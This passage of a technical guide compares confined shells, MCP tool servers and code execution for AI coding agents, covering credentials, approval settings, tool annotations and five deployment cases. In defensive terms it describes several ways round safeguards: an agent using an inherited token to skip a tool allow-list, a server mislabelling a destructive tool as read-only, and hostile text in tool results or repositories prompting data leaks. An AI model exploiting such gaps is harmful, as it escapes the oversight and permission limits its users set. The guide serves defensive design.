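| Carey | Tool definitions for Cloudflare's API, before any task | 1.17 million tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
| Navid | Checking eight engineers' expenses | 110,473 tokens | 15,919 tokens |
| Red Hat | Identical tasks with both designs | Baseline | 53% less token overhead |

The two largest savings come mainly from leaving out tool definitions, which a harness can also do by loading schemas on demand. Cloudflare puts the definitions at about 244,000 tokens with only required parameters, so the baseline depends on how the server presents its tools. Navid's test is the best guide to what an agent saves by keeping data out of the context, although Navid chose a task that suits the method.

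Using code doesn't seem to make models worse at calling tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites a comparison in which code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of 14 models.

#### Keys and approvals

In Varda and Pai's design, the sandbox has no internet access. The program receives an object, called a binding, for each connected tool server. When the program calls a function on a binding, the harness adds the login to the request and forwards it to the server. A binding works much like a capability, because the program can use the server only through that object.

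The model can be prevented from writing code that leaks a key, as Varda and Pai conclude it is, only if no tool returns one. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* therefore warns developers not to expose credentials in tool results.

Code execution can also make approvals less precise. In Varda and Pai's version, each call still passes through the harness, which could block a particular tool. With Carey's server, the harness receives only a call to `execute`, whether the code reads a setting or deletes a website. Approving `execute` by name is therefore much like approving any shell command. Cloudflare tells developers to check permissions when each request leaves the sandbox, and its server limits the login to permissions the user selected.

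*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) identifies another risk. Tool results go straight into running code, so hostile text in them can cause problems that ordinary parameter checks would miss. A program can also call a tool many times in a loop, which Navid recommends allowing only for tools that are safe to repeat.

Anthropic acknowledges that setting up a secure place to run the code adds work. A coding agent with a sandbox already has much of what it needs for this, but code execution is most useful when large results pass between services. Codex's code mode was still under development and off by default in September 2026.

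### A confined shell with tool servers for outside services

For everyday coding, the simplest combination is a confined shell for local work and a few tools for outside services. In Codex, it could look like this:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"

[shell_environment_policy]
ignore_default_excludes = false

[mcp_servers.github]
url = "https://github-mcp.example.com/mcp"
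bearer_token_env_var = "GITHUB_TOKEN"
enabled_tools = ["list_issues", "create_pull_request"]
```

The `enabled_tools` line allows only two tools. The `shell_environment_policy` setting keeps the GitHub token out of the shell. According to OpenAI's sample configuration, commands otherwise inherit environment variables, even those whose names contain words such as `TOKEN`. The agent could then bypass the list of tools by using the token directly. The developer also has to keep other GitHub logins, such as the one `gh` stores, out of the shell's reach.

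#### Approval by declared effects

A harness can also use labels on tools to decide when to ask for approval. In MCP, a server can attach `readOnlyHint` to a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` to one that may delete or overwrite something. A tool without these labels counts as potentially destructive under the specification's defaults.

OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for a tool whose annotations mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. Users can also block an app's destructive tools without a prompt by setting `destructive_enabled = false` for that app, according to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026).

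Codex added another option, `writes`, in July 2026. *The Writes Mode* (2026) explains that `writes` lets tools declared read-only run without approval and requires approval for all others, including unlabelled ones. Each approval covers only one call.

These settings rely on labels that the server's author wrote. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only, and the `writes` option would let that tool run without a prompt. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge this and recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

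Many honest servers also lack useful labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 194 servers with tools and found that 122 labelled none of them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers. About 66 per cent had a `destructiveHint` value, but most of those were also labelled read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Only 3.1 per cent of all the tools were declared destructive. The researchers didn't call the tools, so they couldn't tell how many of the others might destroy data.

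Even an accurate label covers only one tool, so it can't show whether the agent's tools together complete Willison's "lethal trifecta".

A server can prompt the user for confirmation only if the harness supports such prompts. Otherwise the server must either proceed or refuse without asking, and *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define which. If the harness and the server each rely on the other to get confirmation, a destructive call may run without anyone's approval.

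Labels from a trusted server are useful for reducing unnecessary prompts, but they can't replace a list of permitted tools and a narrow login.

### Where people disagree

Some programmers use the shell by default. Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and libraries did the same jobs better. By October 2026, he was using MCP outside coding agents, searching his own blog from Claude through an MCP plugin.

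In *MCP vs CLI*, Onur Solmaz (2026) argues that the real choice is whether to give the agent a computer. A tool server that runs any shell command gives the agent the same power as a shell. Solmaz prefers tool servers on a developer's own machine and a shell in the cloud, where the agent has a machine to itself. Built-in sandboxes weaken the case for local tool servers because they make a local shell easier to confine. Solmaz considers isolated cloud agents free of risk, but isolation doesn't protect services the agent can log in to.

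Others would use MCP wherever a request crosses a trust boundary, that is, goes to a system with a different owner or different rights. Malik and colleagues recommend such a hybrid, and Wood's argument for keeping credentials away from unattended agents also supports it. Named operations are most valuable at these boundaries, but a narrowly scoped token or a proxy with suitable rules may enforce the same limit without a tool server.

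Varda and Pai treat MCP mainly as transport and describe it as "really just an RPC interface with attached documentation". RPC, or remote procedure call, lets a program call a function on another machine. They value MCP because it provides a standard way to connect to a service, log in and find its documentation. The model can then call the tools directly or through code. This describes the protocol well, but someone still has to decide what each login and tool may do.

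These preferences partly reflect different kinds of work. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels on tools.

### Five cases

#### A developer on a trusted project

A process sandbox around the shell is usually enough. The developer knows the code and is there to answer prompts, so the main risks are mistakes and malicious packages, and the sandbox limits both. For outside services, a familiar command-line program often takes the least work. A tool server is worth adding if it provides a missing operation or blocks an operation that the agent's login would allow.

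#### An unfamiliar repository

The agent should work in a container or virtual machine with no valuable credentials and no tool servers connected to private data, because the repository may contain hostile code or hostile text for the agent to read. If the agent can also read the company's issue tracker, an attacker needs only a way to send the data out.

The repository's settings also need checking, since they can define tool servers that start on the user's machine. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that Codex loads a project's own settings only after the user trusts the project, so it makes sense to read them before trusting it.

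#### An unattended cloud agent

A virtual machine can give the agent a full shell without exposing anyone's computer, but the agent's logins should be kept outside it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent more limited credentials for the repository.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody can answer prompts, so the developer has to decide in advance which operations to allow. The `writes` option is unsuitable because Codex would wait indefinitely for an answer. A fixed list of tools can let the agent open a pull request and leave merging to a person. The developer also needs to check what each server does when it can't get confirmation from a user.

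#### A production database

The agent's shell should have no login for the database and no network route to it, because a sandbox can't distinguish a query that reads a table from one that deletes it. A tool server can instead offer a few specific queries, using a database account that can only read. Both limits matter because a general tool such as `run_sql` accepts any query, and labelling it read-only doesn't change what the account can do.

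If the agent has to change data, each permitted change can have its own tool that requires a person's approval for every use. The agent can still develop and test those changes in a shell, on a local copy with no real customer data.

Code execution is useful when a query returns personal records, because the program can return a count or summary without sending every row to the model. Anthropic also describes a harness that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the data reaches the model, then restores the real values when the program passes them to another tool.

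#### A service acting for many customers

Each customer should have a separate login to a remote tool server. If the agent used one login with access to everyone's data, it could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, and hostile text from one customer might lead it to reveal another customer's records. With separate logins, the service can refuse such a request. The harness has to take the customer's identity from the sign-in, because a model could be tricked into entering someone else's name as a parameter.

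In ChatGPT's business workspaces, an administrator can add a custom MCP app for everyone, but each user must link their own account before using it, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*.

A shared server also spreads the cost of building and running it. Malik and colleagues estimate that MCP breaks even with command-line tools at about five users, though the exact number will depend on the service.

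If the agent also runs code, each customer needs a separate sandbox so that files and running processes don't carry over between customers. Cloudflare's lightweight JavaScript sandboxes start in a few milliseconds, so a service can create one for each program and delete it afterwards. A project that needs compilers and a shell requires a container or virtual machine instead.
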